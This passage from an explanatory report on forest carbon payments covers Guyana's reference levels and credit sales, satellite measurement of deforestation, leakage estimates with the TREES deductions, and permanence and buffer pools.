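| Reference level | 75,000 | 25,000 | 100,000 |
| Clearing under the scheme | 60,000 | 0 | 60,000 |
| Result that earns payment | 15,000 | 25,000 | 40,000 |

Country B earns money for doing nothing new, but the payers together pay for no more than the real 40,000-hectare fall in clearing, because country A gets no credit for the first 25,000 hectares of its reduction. If B joins alone, the payer credits it with 25,000 hectares even though clearing does not fall.

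Only Guyana used the method. Brazil's level in the Amazon Fund was its full historical average, with no deduction to offset payments to countries like Guyana. The governments of Guyana and Norway knew this, and wrote in their 2009 note that the method would ensure additionality if it applied to all forest countries. They described the 2011 ceiling as a substitute until a global system existed, but no such system followed.

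### Was there a threat?

Critics replied that success was built into the reference level, and the figures support them. The highest deforestation rate in the first five years of the agreement was 0.079 per cent, in 2012, less than a third of the reference level. Guyana would have had a large result to report in each of those years whatever its officials did. Global Witness argued in *Guyana sees three-fold increase in deforestation* that "only a dramatic reduction in the baseline rate" would show that the agreement was protecting forest.

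Guyana was less certain to stay below the 0.1 per cent cut-off, at which Norway would have paid nothing. A jump in the gold price had drawn miners into the forest, and clearing in 2012 came within about 4,000 hectares of that limit. The threat was therefore real, but it came from gold mining rather than from ranchers leaving Brazil, and clearing never approached 0.275 per cent. The agreement makes more sense as an annual fee for keeping clearing under a ceiling than as a purchase of 13 million tonnes of avoided emissions. To find out whether the fee reduced clearing, evaluators have compared Guyana with similar forest elsewhere.

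Birdsall and Busch took a favourable view, writing that the reference level "has succeeded as the basis for making payments-for-performance" and that Norway paid less in years of higher clearing. They also worried that about $40 million a year was too little to compete with mining. REDD-Monitor, a website critical of forest carbon schemes, published a point-by-point reply. The reply cited Jagdeo's 2009 promise to large loggers and miners that they could continue with "business as usual" unless outside monitors insisted on changes. If that promise held, the payments gave those companies no reason to clear less forest.

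### From Norway's payments to carbon credits

In 2015 Guyana applied the blended method to emissions instead of forest area and submitted a reference level of 46.3 million tonnes a year to the UN. The proposal divides this total by cause, with 49 per cent for mining, 20 per cent for forestry and smaller shares for roads, farming and hydropower. The government calculated the total from the global average and then applied these round percentages to it, rather than forecasting what each industry would do. It describes the resulting tonnages as indicative.

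Guyana then reported very large results, including 37.2 million tonnes for 2022, according to UNFCCC's *Submissions provided by Country*. That figure implies that actual emissions were only about 9.1 million tonnes. The reference level that Guyana submitted in 2025, including the upward adjustment that the UN experts queried, is 32.7 million tonnes. Against that level, the same emissions would have produced a result of 23.6 million tonnes, more than a third less.

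The TREES standard has its own rule for high-forest, low-deforestation countries. It sets the reference level at a country's average past emissions plus a small fraction of the carbon in its forests. The fraction is larger for countries with more forest cover and less clearing. Guyana was the first country to receive credits under the standard, with 33.5 million for 2016 to 2020. Its UN results for the same five years total 181 million tonnes. TREES deductions for risk and uncertainty explain part of the difference, but most of it comes from the choice of reference level. The objection to Norway's formula also applies to the TREES rule, because the added carbon is an allowance for a possible threat rather than a measured one.

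In December 2022 Hess, an American oil company with a share in Guyana's largest offshore field, agreed to buy 37.5 million of the country's credits for at least $750 million, or $20 each. Guyana's table of results shows Hess paying for 2.5 million tonnes from each year between 2016 and 2021. An over-generous reference level does more harm in this sale than in Norway's deal because Hess, unlike Norway, can use what it pays for as an offset.

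The sales have brought Guyana substantial income, including about $69 million for villages between 2023 and 2025 (Watkins, 2026, *Rupununi Village Carbon Money Needs Markets*). Pressure on the forest may also be growing. Watkins expects paving the road from the town of Linden to the Brazilian border to cut a drive of more than 12 hours to about four. The allowance is meant partly to cover this kind of easier access.

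Ghana became only the third country to receive TREES credits in November 2026, after Guyana and Costa Rica, according to The New Statesman's *Ghana secures 6.57 million forest carbon credits under ART TREES* (2026). Its buyers will pay about $43 million for 4 million credits, or just under $11 each. Guyana received a higher price, although it has lost far less of its forest and the threat there was harder to demonstrate. Gabon, which is heavily forested like Guyana, received $17 million from Norway in 2021 for past results. It agreed a deal for 6 million tonnes of credits shortly before Ghana's announcement, according to allAfrica's *African Leaders Push To Cash In On Forests* (2026).

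Guyana is now also seeking money for the wildlife in its forests through an international group, the Global Biodiversity Alliance. In *Questions for the Global Biodiversity Alliance* (2026), a Kaieteur News columnist asked why a country that has already sold carbon credits for conserving a forest should be paid again for the same trees. If the carbon money is enough to keep the forest standing, the second payment protects nothing more. Jagdeo, now vice-president, is more concerned that the money may not arrive. In November 2026 he urged governments to honour their promises because forest countries need to know they can count on them, according to Ignite News' *Jagdeo urges countries to honour forest finance commitments* (2026).

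## Measuring forest loss by satellite

Once a payer has accepted a reference level, the payment depends on how much forest the country cleared. Guyana cleared less than one hectare in every thousand in 2012. Analysts have to find these clearings in satellite images, estimate how many they missed, and convert the hectares into tonnes of carbon dioxide.

### From image to invoice

Measuring forest loss requires a definition of forest. Guyana counts land as forest if tree crowns cover at least 30 per cent of it. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization also requires that the land be legally designated for forest use. Global Forest Watch (2026), an online monitoring service, notes that satellite images cannot show this designation. Brazil's official figure for forest loss covers only primary forest, so it excludes the clearing of regrown forest.

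Analysts then compare images from different dates and mark where forest has disappeared, either by eye or with software. The resulting map contains errors in both directions. It may show a patch of bare rock as a clearing and miss a real clearing under haze. To correct for this, analysts pick random points in each part of the map, examine them in finer images and record what happened there. They then calculate:

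estimated clearing = (area mapped as cleared × share of its points truly cleared) + (area mapped as standing × share of its points truly cleared)

Suppose a country has 5 million hectares of forest and a reference level of 50,000 hectares a year.

| Mapped as | Area in hectares | Points checked | Points truly cleared | Estimated clearing in hectares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared | 30,000 | 400 | 360 | 27,000 |
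| Standing | 4,970,000 | 2,000 | 4 | 9,940 |
| Total | 5,000,000 | 2,400 | 364 | 36,940 |

The map missed clearing at only four of the 2,000 points in standing forest, but each of those points represents almost 2,500 hectares.

A different random sample would have given a different estimate. For each row, the standard error is the area multiplied by √(*p*(1 − *p*)/(*n* − 1)), where *p* is the share of points truly cleared and *n* is the number checked. This is about 450 hectares for the first row and 4,970 for the second. The combined standard error is the square root of the sum of their squares, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 9,800 hectares either side of the estimate. About 95 in 100 such samples would produce an interval that contains the true figure. The calculation is approximate because the sample included only four missed clearings.

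The payments below use the Amazon Fund's rates of 367 tonnes of carbon dioxide per hectare and $5 a tonne.

| Figure used for clearing | Hectares cleared | Hectares below reference level | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map without correction | 30,000 | 20,000 | $37 million |
| Low end of interval | 27,200 | 22,800 | $42 million |
| Central estimate | 36,940 | 13,060 | $24 million |
| High end of interval | 46,700 | 3,300 | $6 million |

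The result is the difference between the reference level and the cleared area, so an uncertainty of 26 per cent in the cleared area becomes 75 per cent in the result. If the analysts had found five missed clearings instead of four, the payment would have fallen by $4.6 million. Checking 8,000 points in the standing forest instead of 2,000 would roughly halve the interval.

A payer that uses the central estimate will overpay in some years and underpay in others. Using the cautious end of the interval instead makes overpayment rare, which matters if the payer wants to use the tonnes as offsets. But this country would then receive only $6 million, which would give it a good reason to pay for more checking.

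The carbon figure comes from field plots, where crews measure the trees. The payment is proportional to this figure, so an estimate 10 per cent too high adds 10 per cent to the invoice. An outside auditor may check the calculation before the payer releases the money.

### PRODES and DETER

Brazil's space research institute, INPE, monitors the Amazon with two systems. PRODES produces the annual figure that the Amazon Fund uses, and DETER sends frequent alerts so that inspectors can reach a clearing while people are still working there. Global Forest Watch's *3 Ways Governments Can Prevent Fake Data on Forests* cites a study suggesting that satellite alerts helped Brazilian law enforcement prevent 59,500 square kilometres of clearing between 2007 and 2011.

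PRODES measures the complete removal of primary forest between August and the following July. According to INPE's *Estimativa de desmatamento na Amazônia Legal para 2025 é de 5.796 km2*, analysts now map clearings down to 1 hectare but count only patches larger than 6.25 hectares, to keep the figures comparable with those since 1988. For payments, this consistency matters more than completeness, because if Brazil started counting smaller patches without recalculating its reference level, clearing would appear to rise even if the actual rate had stayed the same.

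DETER is faster than PRODES but less detailed. Its coarser images miss more small clearings, and cloud can hide others for weeks. It dates each clearing by when it was detected, which may be in the next PRODES year. But it also reports degraded and burnt forest, so the total of all its alerts is not comparable with PRODES. For the year to July 2019, DETER's clearing alerts came to about 6,800 square kilometres, while the first PRODES estimate was about 9,800.

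INPE also uses the alerts to decide which images to analyse first. For its first 2025 estimate, it analysed 282 of the region's 516 image tiles. These covered at least 90 per cent of the previous year's clearing, at least 90 per cent of the new alerts and 81 municipalities that the government had singled out for enforcement. INPE estimated that 5,796 square kilometres had been cleared, 11 per cent less than the year before.

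To test this figure, INPE recalculated it 3,000 times, each time with a random 90% of the tiles, and got results between 4,738 and 6,929 square kilometres. The range shows how much the estimate depends on the choice of tiles. It does not measure how accurately the analysts labelled the clearings, which requires checking points against finer images.

Between 2000 and 2024, cloud hid an average of 266,165 square kilometres a year from PRODES, an area larger than the United Kingdom. INPE now combines optical images with radar, which works through cloud, and could observe all of the selected tiles for the 2025 estimate. The images were also taken within 48 days, compared with an average of about 170 in earlier years, which reduces the number of clearings counted in the wrong year.

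### How Guyana built its system

Before 2009 the Guyana Forestry Commission could map logging concessions but not track forest loss across the country. Norad's *Guyana MRV Support* (2020), an evaluation that Norway's aid agency commissioned from the consultancy LTS International, describes how that changed. The first annual report used images from the American Landsat satellites, which were too coarse to show degradation well. From 2011 to 2014 the commission bought sharper commercial images. It then switched to free images from Landsat and the European Sentinel satellites, partly so that monitoring could continue if Norway stopped paying.

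Field crews measured more than a hundred carbon plots in Guyana. Foreign consultants doubted the high carbon stocks until they realised that the country's trees grow slowly and have very dense wood. Officials had thought shifting cultivation might account for as much as 10 per cent of emissions, but the measurements showed that it accounted for 1 or 2 per cent. Villagers trained to use GPS visited places that the map showed as cleared and sometimes found bare rock instead.

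Durham University tested the accuracy of the maps. The certification company DNV audited the results every year and approved every report. Its lead auditor, who had also designed the audit procedure, put the team's accuracy at about 98 per cent and suggested that the team could safely aim for a lower figure.

Such percentages can be misleading, because a map that showed no clearing in Guyana would have been right about more than 99.9 per cent of the forest in 2012. The payment depends on the error in the cleared area. Under Norway's sliding scale, each hectare cleared that year lowered the maximum payment by about $9,000, so an error of 5 per cent in the cleared area would have changed it by about $6.5 million. The auditors also had no control over the reference level, which was far more doubtful.

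The evaluators praised the data and the staff. One consultant rated Guyana's system above Brazil's, but the consultants the evaluators quoted had helped to build Guyana's system. Guyana's reports to the UN were less careful than its reports to Norway. The data were a year old when other agencies received them, too late to catch illegal miners in the act. The villagers' monitoring had largely stalled after the 2015 election.

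Running the system cost $1 million a year, of which Norway paid $650,000. At that rate, monitoring cost about 4 per cent of what Norway paid for results over the decade. The cost hardly depends on the size of the result, so if Norway had used Guyana's own historical average as the reference level, with a maximum payment of $10 million a year, monitoring would have cost at least a tenth of the payment.

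Guyana's forestry commission was short of money by 2019 and paid some staff late. Reporting under the agreement with Norway took nearly 30 per cent of its staff time and budget. The evaluators expected oil revenue to make the monitoring system easily affordable, but were not sure that the country's politicians would see a reason to keep it.

### What satellites miss

Satellites are good at detecting large clearings in dense forest, but degradation is harder to detect because loggers who take a few valuable trees leave most of the canopy in place. The University of Maryland's global map, which Global Forest Watch publishes, divides the land into squares 30 metres across and records a loss only where at least half the tree cover in a square has gone. The European Union's tropical forest map has a separate class for lighter damage, so it records more disturbance. Much of the apparent disagreement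 between the two maps came from what they counted. When Global Forest Watch left out fires and degradation, both showed about 2.7 million hectares of loss across the tropics in 2025.

Farmers who know about PRODES's 6.25-hectare threshold could clear smaller plots to stay below it. Global Forest Watch checked for this in the Maryland data for the Brazilian Amazon. Excluding fires, losses in 2025 fell by 43 per cent in patches below the threshold and by 39 per cent in larger patches, so there was no sign of such a shift that year. The threshold also cannot explain why PRODES showed a fall of only 12 per cent. The Maryland data run from January to December and include natural and partial losses that PRODES leaves out, which may account for some of the difference.

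Smoke also delays detection, so some forest that burned in late 2024 appears in the Maryland data for 2025. Small mixed farms are hard to identify because young and scattered crops do not look like a plantation from above. Forest Trends reports that Çelik and Flach, using agricultural censuses, attributed 74 per cent of the world's palm oil to small farms, while an earlier estimate from satellite images attributed 27 per cent to them.

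### Indonesia's competing figures

In March 2026 the environmental group Auriga Nusantara estimated that Indonesia had lost 433,751 hectares of forest to deforestation in 2025, up from 261,575 the year before (Auriga Nusantara's *Deforestation status in Indonesia 2025* (2026)). The forestry ministry had counted 166,000 hectares in the first nine months of 2025 (The Caravel's *Deforestation in Indonesia Dramatically Rose in 2025*), a monthly rate about half of Auriga's.

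The ministry counts only permanent deforestation, while Auriga includes temporary loss and patches as small as a quarter of a hectare, according to Mongabay's *Indonesia's deforestation surges 66% in 2025, reversing years of decline* (2026). The ministry's minimum patch size was 6.25 hectares when Goldman, Said and Hamzah compared its method with the University of Maryland's in *Indonesia Tree Cover Loss and National Deforestation Data Explained* (2018).

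The ministry also counted timber plantations as forest, though not rubber or oil palm. When a company harvests a plantation for pulp, the ministry therefore records a forest loss even though no natural forest has been cleared. When the replanted trees mature five to seven years later, it records a gain, which can cancel out a loss of rainforest in the net figure. For 2024, the ministry reported 216,200 hectares of gross deforestation, then subtracted 40,800 hectares of reforestation to reach a net figure of 175,400, according to The Jakarta Post's *Deforestation climbed to 175,000 ha in 2024, ministry admits* (2025).

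Global Forest Watch applied rules similar to Auriga's to the Maryland data and found 410,000 hectares of loss in 2025, close to Auriga's total. This only partly confirms Auriga's total, because Auriga uses Maryland's alerts to decide where to look. Global Forest Watch also found a much smaller increase from 2024, at 17 per cent in primary forest and 20 per cent in secondary forest, compared with Auriga's 66 per cent. Those percentages imply a 2024 loss of roughly 345,000 hectares, well above Auriga's figure for that year. Since 2025, Auriga has used new methods that detect more of each year's loss, so part of its 66 per cent increase probably comes from better detection.

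Auriga's director, Timer Manurung, told Mongabay that "all data are valid, as long as they adhere to their respective methodologies". That is reasonable for research, but for a payment the two sides must choose one method in advance and apply it to both the reference period and the year the payment covers.

### Who controls the data

Neither the payer nor the recipient has much reason to look for errors that inflate a result, so outsiders are the most likely to do so. They need access to the data, and the scientists who produce the figures need protection from politicians who dislike their findings.

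In July 2019, after DETER alerts had shown a sharp rise in clearing, Brazil's president, Jair Bolsonaro, called INPE's data lies. The institute's director, Ricardo Galvão, publicly defended the data, and the government dismissed him in August. When the PRODES estimate came out in November, it was about 3,000 square kilometres higher than the alerts had indicated.

Brazil published both sets of figures, but Indonesian officials have long resisted releasing digital maps that others can analyse, arguing that someone might alter or misuse them. According to Eco-Business' *Indonesia's forestry ministry takes Greenpeace to court over freedom of information request*, officials who improperly released map data already faced up to two years in prison, or three if the release endangered people or property. Global Forest Watch proposed less drastic protections, including data-sharing agreements and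 digital watermarks that would help users tell an original map from an altered copy.

Under a 2026 regulation, units within Indonesia's forestry ministry collect and process the official map data and check its quality (UNEP, *Regulation of the Indonesian Minister of Forestry No. 2 of 2026*, 2026). In October, during widespread wildfires, the ministry threatened criminal charges against people who copied or used its map data without permission (Hanung, *Government accused of limiting access to forestry data amid raging wildfires*, 2026). Critics accused it of restricting data needed to track deforestation and fires.

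Free imagery has made such restrictions less effective. Sentinel satellites provide images at 10-metre resolution about every five days, and INPE, Guyana and Auriga all use them. Google has also released a free world forest map. Forest Trends reported in November 2026 that this map was correct at 95.5 per cent of 8,190 test sites, compared with 93.6 per cent for the European Commission's map. Anyone with the skills can now produce a rival estimate of Indonesia's forest loss. But the images do not show concession boundaries or how the ministry classified each patch, so without the official maps outsiders cannot trace exactly where their figure differs from the ministry's.

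## Leakage: when clearing moves elsewhere

Clearing is counted only within an agreed area. A rancher who spares a forest covered by payments may clear one outside that area, and the payer then owes money for a reduction that clearing in another valley or country has partly offset.

### Movers and markets

In activity shifting, the people or firms that would have cleared the forest covered by the payments clear a different one. Slides from the Wildlife Conservation Society (WCS) distinguish local residents from migrants. Residents tend to clear land close to a project, so developers monitor a ring around it, called the leakage belt, and compare clearing there with a baseline. Migrants who would have settled in the project area may go far beyond the belt. Developers can also get the belt's baseline wrong, because it is another forecast.

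Companies can move much further than farmers. *The transboundary displacement of deforestation under REDD* (Ingalls, 2018) describes timber extraction as easy to move from place to place, and forest change as increasingly linked to global supply chains and to foreign investors who acquire large areas of land.

Market leakage happens through prices, even if nobody moves. If a protected forest never becomes pasture, less beef reaches the market and the price rises slightly. Ranchers who have never heard of the scheme then find it worth clearing a little more forest. Nobody can trace a particular cleared hectare in Paraguay to a payment in Brazil, so economists estimate market leakage from how producers and buyers respond to prices.

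### The market calculation

Two numbers describe those responses. The price elasticity of supply, *e*, is the percentage by which producers increase output when the price rises by 1 per cent. The price elasticity of demand, *E*, is the percentage change in purchases after the same price rise, and is negative because buyers purchase less.

Take a market of 1,000 tonnes of beef a year in which *e* is 1 and *E* is −0.5, and a forest scheme that keeps 15 tonnes off the market. The price rises until supply and demand match again. A 1 per cent rise is enough, because other ranchers produce about 10 tonnes more and buyers do without 5. Two thirds of the lost beef therefore comes from somewhere else. For any small scheme,

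leaked share = *e* / (*e* − *E*)

provided that each extra tonne of beef costs as much forest carbon as the tonne it replaces. Other elasticities give very different answers.

| | *E* = −0.25 | *E* = −0.5 | *E* = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 0.5 | 67% | 50% | 33% |
| *e* = 1 | 80% | 67% | 50% |
| *e* = 2 | 89% | 80% | 67% |

Leakage is worst where farmers can expand easily and buyers will pay more rather than go without.

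The full version comes from Murray, McCarl and Lee (2004), in *Estimating Leakage from Forest Carbon Sequestration Programs*:

leaked share = *e* / (*e* − *E*(1 + *φ*)) × *C*ₙ / *C*ᵣ

*φ* is the supply the scheme withdraws divided by the supply that remains. *C*ᵣ is the carbon saved for each unit of product given up in the protected forest, and *C*ₙ is the carbon lost for each extra unit produced elsewhere. If *e* is 1, *E* is −1, *φ* is 0.1 and *C*ᵣ equals *C*ₙ, leakage cancels just under half the carbon benefit.

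The carbon ratio can matter more than the elasticities. If the replacement beef in the earlier example comes from savanna and releases a third as much carbon per tonne, leakage falls from 67 to 22 per cent. If it comes from ranches that clear twice as much equally dense forest per tonne of beef, leakage is 133 per cent and the scheme raises emissions. If farmers produce the extra output by improving yields on existing fields, there is almost no leakage.

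A larger *φ* lowers the leaked share, because fewer producers are left to replace the lost supply. Murray and colleagues use this to argue that small projects can't ignore leakage, contrary to common belief. A small project has no visible effect on the world price, but it leaks at least as large a share of its benefit as a big one.

Some timber is hard to replace, which should reduce leakage. The researchers allow for this in another version of the formula but warn against relying on it. Mahogany has few close substitutes, but a buyer who cannot get it from one site in Bolivia can look elsewhere in Bolivia or in Brazil. Buyers who insist on mahogany are also less sensitive to its price, which increases leakage.

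### What happened in practice

One of the best-documented cases began in the 1990s, when the US government restricted logging in the old-growth national forests of the Pacific Northwest, mainly to protect endangered species. The harvest on public land there fell by about 85 per cent in ten years. Wear and Murray used a statistical model of the softwood lumber market to estimate who replaced the lost timber. Between 1990 and 1995 the federal harvest in the West was about 2.1 billion board feet a year lower (a board foot is a plank one foot square and one inch thick).

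| Where producers cut more | Extra harvest, million board feet a year | Running total of leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Private land in the West | 895 | 43% |
| US South | 300 | 58% |
| Canada | 550 | 84% |

Murray and colleagues put the model's elasticities, 0.46 for supply and −0.06 for demand, into their formula and got 87 per cent. They present the closeness of this result to the model's 84 per cent as support for the formula, but the support is weaker than it looks because the elasticities come from the same model.

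Those figures are for timber, and carbon leakage can differ. When the researchers simulated carbon with a model of American farming and forestry, leakage was only 16 per cent from protecting old growth in the Pacific Northwest, but 68 per cent from protecting mature forest in the south-central states. Loggers kept out of the dense north-western forests moved to younger ones that hold less carbon, while those kept out of the southern forests moved to ones that hold more. Around the Great Lakes, leakage exceeded 90 per cent when owners could neither convert their forest to farmland nor log it. Land and timber markets work unusually well in the United States, so the researchers think their estimates may be at the upper end of the range for other countries.

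Vietnam's forests have been expanding since 1992. Meyfroidt and Lambin (2009), in *Forest transition in Vietnam and displacement of deforestation abroad*, estimated that the recovery moved the extraction of about 49 million cubic metres of wood to other countries (uncertainty range 34 to 70 million), equal to 39 per cent of the regrowth between 1987 and 2006. Roughly half of Vietnam's wood imports were illegal. Only 58 per cent of the displacement came from Vietnam's restrictions on logging. The rest came from rising consumption and exports, which would have drawn in foreign wood anyway. Leakage in the strict sense was therefore about 23 per cent of the regrowth.

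Vietnam was not unusual. *Forest transitions, trade, and the global displacement of land use* (2010) covers seven developing countries that had gone from losing forest to gaining it, and estimates that the land-use change associated with their net wood trade equalled 74 per cent of the area they reforested. That figure excludes trade in farm products. A country that exports more food than it imports spares some land abroad, which reduces its net displacement.

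The most closely studied case in farming is the Amazon soy moratorium, under which Brazil's main soy traders agreed in 2006 not to buy soy grown on newly cleared land in the Amazon. Gibbs, Rausch and colleagues (2015) found in *Brazil's Soy Moratorium* that nearly 30 per cent of new soy fields in the Amazon replaced forest in the two years before the agreement, compared with about 1 per cent by 2014. In the Cerrado, the neighbouring savanna that the agreement did not cover, between 11 and 23 per cent of each year's soy expansion still replaced native vegetation. This is consistent with leakage but does not prove it, since farmers were already ploughing up the Cerrado before 2006.

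In *Leakage does not fully offset soy supply-chain efforts to reduce deforestation in Brazil*, Villoria, Garrett and colleagues (2022) estimated that clearing elsewhere in Brazil offsets 43 to 50 per cent of the reduction in deforestation from such soy policies. Leakage to other countries was insignificant because much of the displaced production moved to existing farmland in the United States. Vietnam's timber restrictions, by contrast, pushed logging abroad.

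The estimate also depends on when leakage is measured. Landowners who sell carbon credits may let their trees grow longer before felling them. *A Global Assessment of Regional Forest Carbon Leakage* simulates such projects and finds that loggers elsewhere in the world partly make up for the delayed harvests. When the project's trees reach felling age, its harvest rises above the baseline and logging elsewhere falls. An evaluator who stops counting before then will overestimate leakage.

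### What a national count includes

If Brazil's soy farmers leave the Amazon and clear the Cerrado, a national figure covering both regions includes the loss, and the payment falls without anyone having to prove why the farmers moved. In the American case, a count limited to the West would have included 43 points of the leakage, and a national count would have included 58. The remaining 26 points were in Canada.

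How much leakage a national count misses depends on the size of the country. Murray and colleagues consider a country that supplies 1 per cent of the world's timber, when world supply has an elasticity of 1 and world demand an elasticity of −1. Foreign suppliers can replace this country's timber so easily that the demand it faces has an elasticity of about −200. With that figure, the short formula gives leakage of 0.5 per cent within the country, while the world elasticities give about 50 per cent worldwide. Almost all of the leakage is abroad, so very little of it appears in the country's own accounts.

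Countries could in principle subtract an estimate of leakage abroad. The Paris Agreement's crediting mechanism, which the UN runs under Article 6.4, requires this. Under UNFCCC's *Addressing leakage in mechanism methodologies*, the area considered "may not be limited to national boundaries". If the spillovers are beneficial on balance, the project must record leakage as zero and earns no extra credits.

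### The TREES deductions

TREES, the standard under which Guyana sells its credits, applies a fixed scale of deductions for leakage inside a country and makes no deduction for leakage outside it. Its operator, Architecture for REDD+ Transactions (ART), set out the scale in version 2.0 of the standard and defended it in its answers to ICAO's *Re-application Form for Emissions Unit Programmes* (2025). ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, decides which credits airlines may use under its offsetting scheme.

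| Share of the country's forest in the programme | Deduction from the result |
|---|---|
| Under 25% | 20% |
| 25–60% | 10% |
| 60–90% | 5% |
| Over 90% | none |

In November 2026 Indonesia registered 38.6 million hectares of forest in nine provinces, according to Republika's *Indonesia Daftarkan 38,6 Juta Hektare Hutan dalam Program REDD+ ART TREES* (2026). That is about two fifths of the country's forest, so on this scale Indonesia would lose 10 per cent of its credits.

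ART argues that measuring leakage directly over a whole province is complicated and expensive, and that measurements under standards that attempt this have typically shown little or no leakage. NewClimate Institute (2018) also points out that the economic and political forces behind clearing are hard to predict, which makes both leakage estimates and baselines less reliable. A fixed deduction at least prevents governments from avoiding a deduction by commissioning their own estimates of zero leakage.

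The size of the deduction is harder to defend. In its filing to ICAO, ART supports the 20 per cent with a few studies. One put leakage from buying out logging concessions in a Bolivian park at 18 per cent over 30 years and 21 per cent over 50. Another found that American farmers ploughed up 20 acres of other land for every 100 acres of cropland they retired. A third estimated 10 to 20 per cent for tree planting in Indonesia. ART also cites Murray and colleagues, but only to support national programmes, and leaves out their estimates of 68 per cent and above.

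With the elasticities used earlier, 1 and −0.5, leakage is 20 per cent only if producing the replacement goods emits less than a third as much carbon as producing the goods they replace. That can happen when farmers expand onto old pasture, but it did not happen with Brazilian soy, where domestic leakage alone was more than twice the highest TREES deduction. If a province with a fifth of its country's forest cut emissions by 10 million tonnes and 45 per cent leaked, the true gain would be 5.5 million tonnes, but TREES would count 8 million after its leakage deduction.

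ART applies no leakage deduction to national REDD+ programmes, but a study it cites (Kuik 2013) estimated leakage from such programmes at 0.5 to 11.3 per cent. All of this leakage must occur in other countries, so a cautious reading would support a deduction of about a tenth even for a programme that covers every forest in the country.

Schneider, Lauer and colleagues at Germany's Oeko-Institut commented on ART's rule revision in *Inputs to the draft ART TREES 3.0 standard* (2025). They accepted that the leakage deduction should shrink as a programme covers more of a country, but found the proposed values unjustified and mostly below published estimates. They also objected that the draft still ignored leakage abroad. They recommended choosing a cautious value from the plausible range instead of treating an uncertain quantity as zero. ART has since adopted version 3.0.

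Isometric, a carbon credit registry, already does something similar in its standard for logged forests. It estimates leakage with a model of the global timber market and deducts at least 10 per cent, even if the model's estimate is lower.

### Bringing more countries in

Wider participation reduces leakage, whereas a deduction only corrects the accounts. In the beef example, suppose that countries with half of the remaining production also agree not to clear more forest, and that their ranchers cannot expand in any other way. A given price rise then produces half as much extra beef, which is equivalent to halving *e*, and leakage falls from 67 to 50 per cent. If such countries have three quarters of the remaining production, it falls to 33 per cent. This is why Norway's climate and forest initiative wants payments to reach low-deforestation countries such as Guyana. However, ranchers in countries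 that have not agreed face a higher price than before and have more reason to clear.

Joining a scheme also doesn't usually commit a country to a limit, because most schemes do not charge countries for exceeding their reference levels. If ranchers move from one country to another and push it over its level, nobody subtracts the excess from the credits of the country they left. The countries that receive the most leakage are therefore the most likely to exceed their reference levels, at which point the payments no longer restrain clearing.

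Charging landowners for clearing forest can reduce leakage. Murray and colleagues simulated an American policy that paid landowners to turn farmland into forest and charged them for the carbon lost when they cleared it. Leakage was between 7 and 17 per cent, compared with roughly 20 to 40 per cent for programmes that only paid for planting. Brazil's 2006 condition that countries take on no obligations would rule out charging countries in the same way.

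## Permanence: what happens if the forest is cleared later

Leakage moves clearing to another place, while a reversal delays it. A government that keeps ranchers out of a forest for a year has not permanently prevented the emissions from clearing it, because the trees are still there and the ranchers can return when the policing or the payments stop. By contrast, a household that heats with clean electricity for a winter permanently avoids that winter's emissions.

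How much later clearing matters depends on whether the payer uses the result to offset its own emissions. Suppose a country keeps a tonne of carbon dioxide in its trees for ten years and then releases it. If Norway pays for that tonne as a reward, the atmosphere holds one tonne less for ten years than it otherwise would. If an airline buys it as an offset and emits a tonne of its own, the atmosphere holds the same amount during those ten years and one tonne more afterwards.

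*Buffer Pools & Beyond* (Gupton, Kuebbing and colleagues, 2026) argues that how long a credit's carbon must stay stored depends on what the buyer claims. To cancel out the long-term warming from fossil fuels, carbon must stay out of the air for 1,000 years or more. A company that only says it has contributed to climate protection needs no such guarantee. Some forests have held their carbon for thousands of years, but nobody can promise that a particular forest will.

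### Deliberate clearing, fire and changes of government

Carbon standards distinguish avoidable reversals, such as an owner felling trees for sale, from unavoidable ones, such as wildfire. If a shared reserve covered deliberate felling at no cost to the owner, the owner could sell the carbon and then the timber. Covering wildfire creates less of this problem, although owners can reduce the risk of fire by thinning trees.

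The distinction is harder to apply to a whole country or province. Farmers clear land deliberately, but the government that sold the credits may not have wanted them to. Schneider and colleagues report that slash-and-burn farming in Mozambique's Zambézia province later reversed all the reductions from a World Bank-supported programme.

A change of government can weaken forest protection across a whole country at once. Schneider and colleagues give the example of Brazil, where deforestation fell considerably and then rose again after political changes. Spreading projects over many sites within Brazil would have done little to guard against that.

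### When lower clearing comes to an end

The avoided deforestation that a payer bought may last even if the country's clearing rises again. For example, a country that would have cleared 50,000 hectares a year without payments might clear 30,000 a year during five years of payments.

| Hectares cleared | No payments | Payments, then the old rate | Payments, then catching up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years 1–5 | 250,000 | 150,000 | 150,000 |
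| Years 6–10 | 250,000 | 250,000 | 350,000 |
| Total | 500,000 | 400,000 | 500,000 |

If clearing returns to the old rate, the country still has 100,000 hectares more forest than it would have had without the payments. Farmers may fell the trees that the payments saved, but others remain standing. If farmers clear faster than the old rate until they have made up the difference, the payments have only delayed the clearing. The same is true if farmers want a limited area, such as the land near roads, and would have stopped once they had cleared it. The delay still has some value because it reduces warming in the meantime and gives the government time to find lasting protection.

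The World Bank's Carbon Fund, the part of its Forest Carbon Partnership Facility (FCPF) that buys emission reductions from forest programmes, defines reversals in line with this reasoning. Under the FCPF's *Buffer Guidelines* (2026), a reversal is a fall in a programme's running total of emission reductions, which happens only when emissions exceed the reference level.

| Million tonnes of carbon dioxide | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
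|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference level | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Actual emissions | 7 | 7 | 6 | 10 | 13 |
| Result for the year | 3 | 3 | 4 | 0 | −3 |
| Running total | 3 | 6 | 10 | 10 | 7 |

In year 4 emissions return to the old level, so the country neither earns nor owes anything. In year 5 it has a reversal of 3 million tonnes.

An inflated reference level therefore hides reversals as well as creating false reductions. Measured against the level Guyana submitted to the UN in 2015, the country's emissions could have risen fivefold from 2022 before this test registered a reversal. The result also depends on which years the reference level is based on. Brazil cleared about 980,000 hectares in the year to July 2019. That was half the Amazon Fund's first reference level, but above the 2006–2015 average of roughly 810,000.

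### How a buffer pool works

Most carbon standards deal with reversals through a buffer pool. Each programme deposits some of its credits in a common account before selling the rest, and the administrator cancels deposited credits when a forest in the scheme loses carbon. Offset Guide, an online introduction to carbon offsets, compares the pool to insurance. The pool can cover even a catastrophic loss at one project if it holds enough credits from the others.

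The Carbon Fund sets each programme's deposit by adding up points for risk. Each point equals 1 per cent of the programme's reductions after a separate deduction for measurement uncertainty.

| Source of risk | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed minimum | 10 | 10 | 10 |
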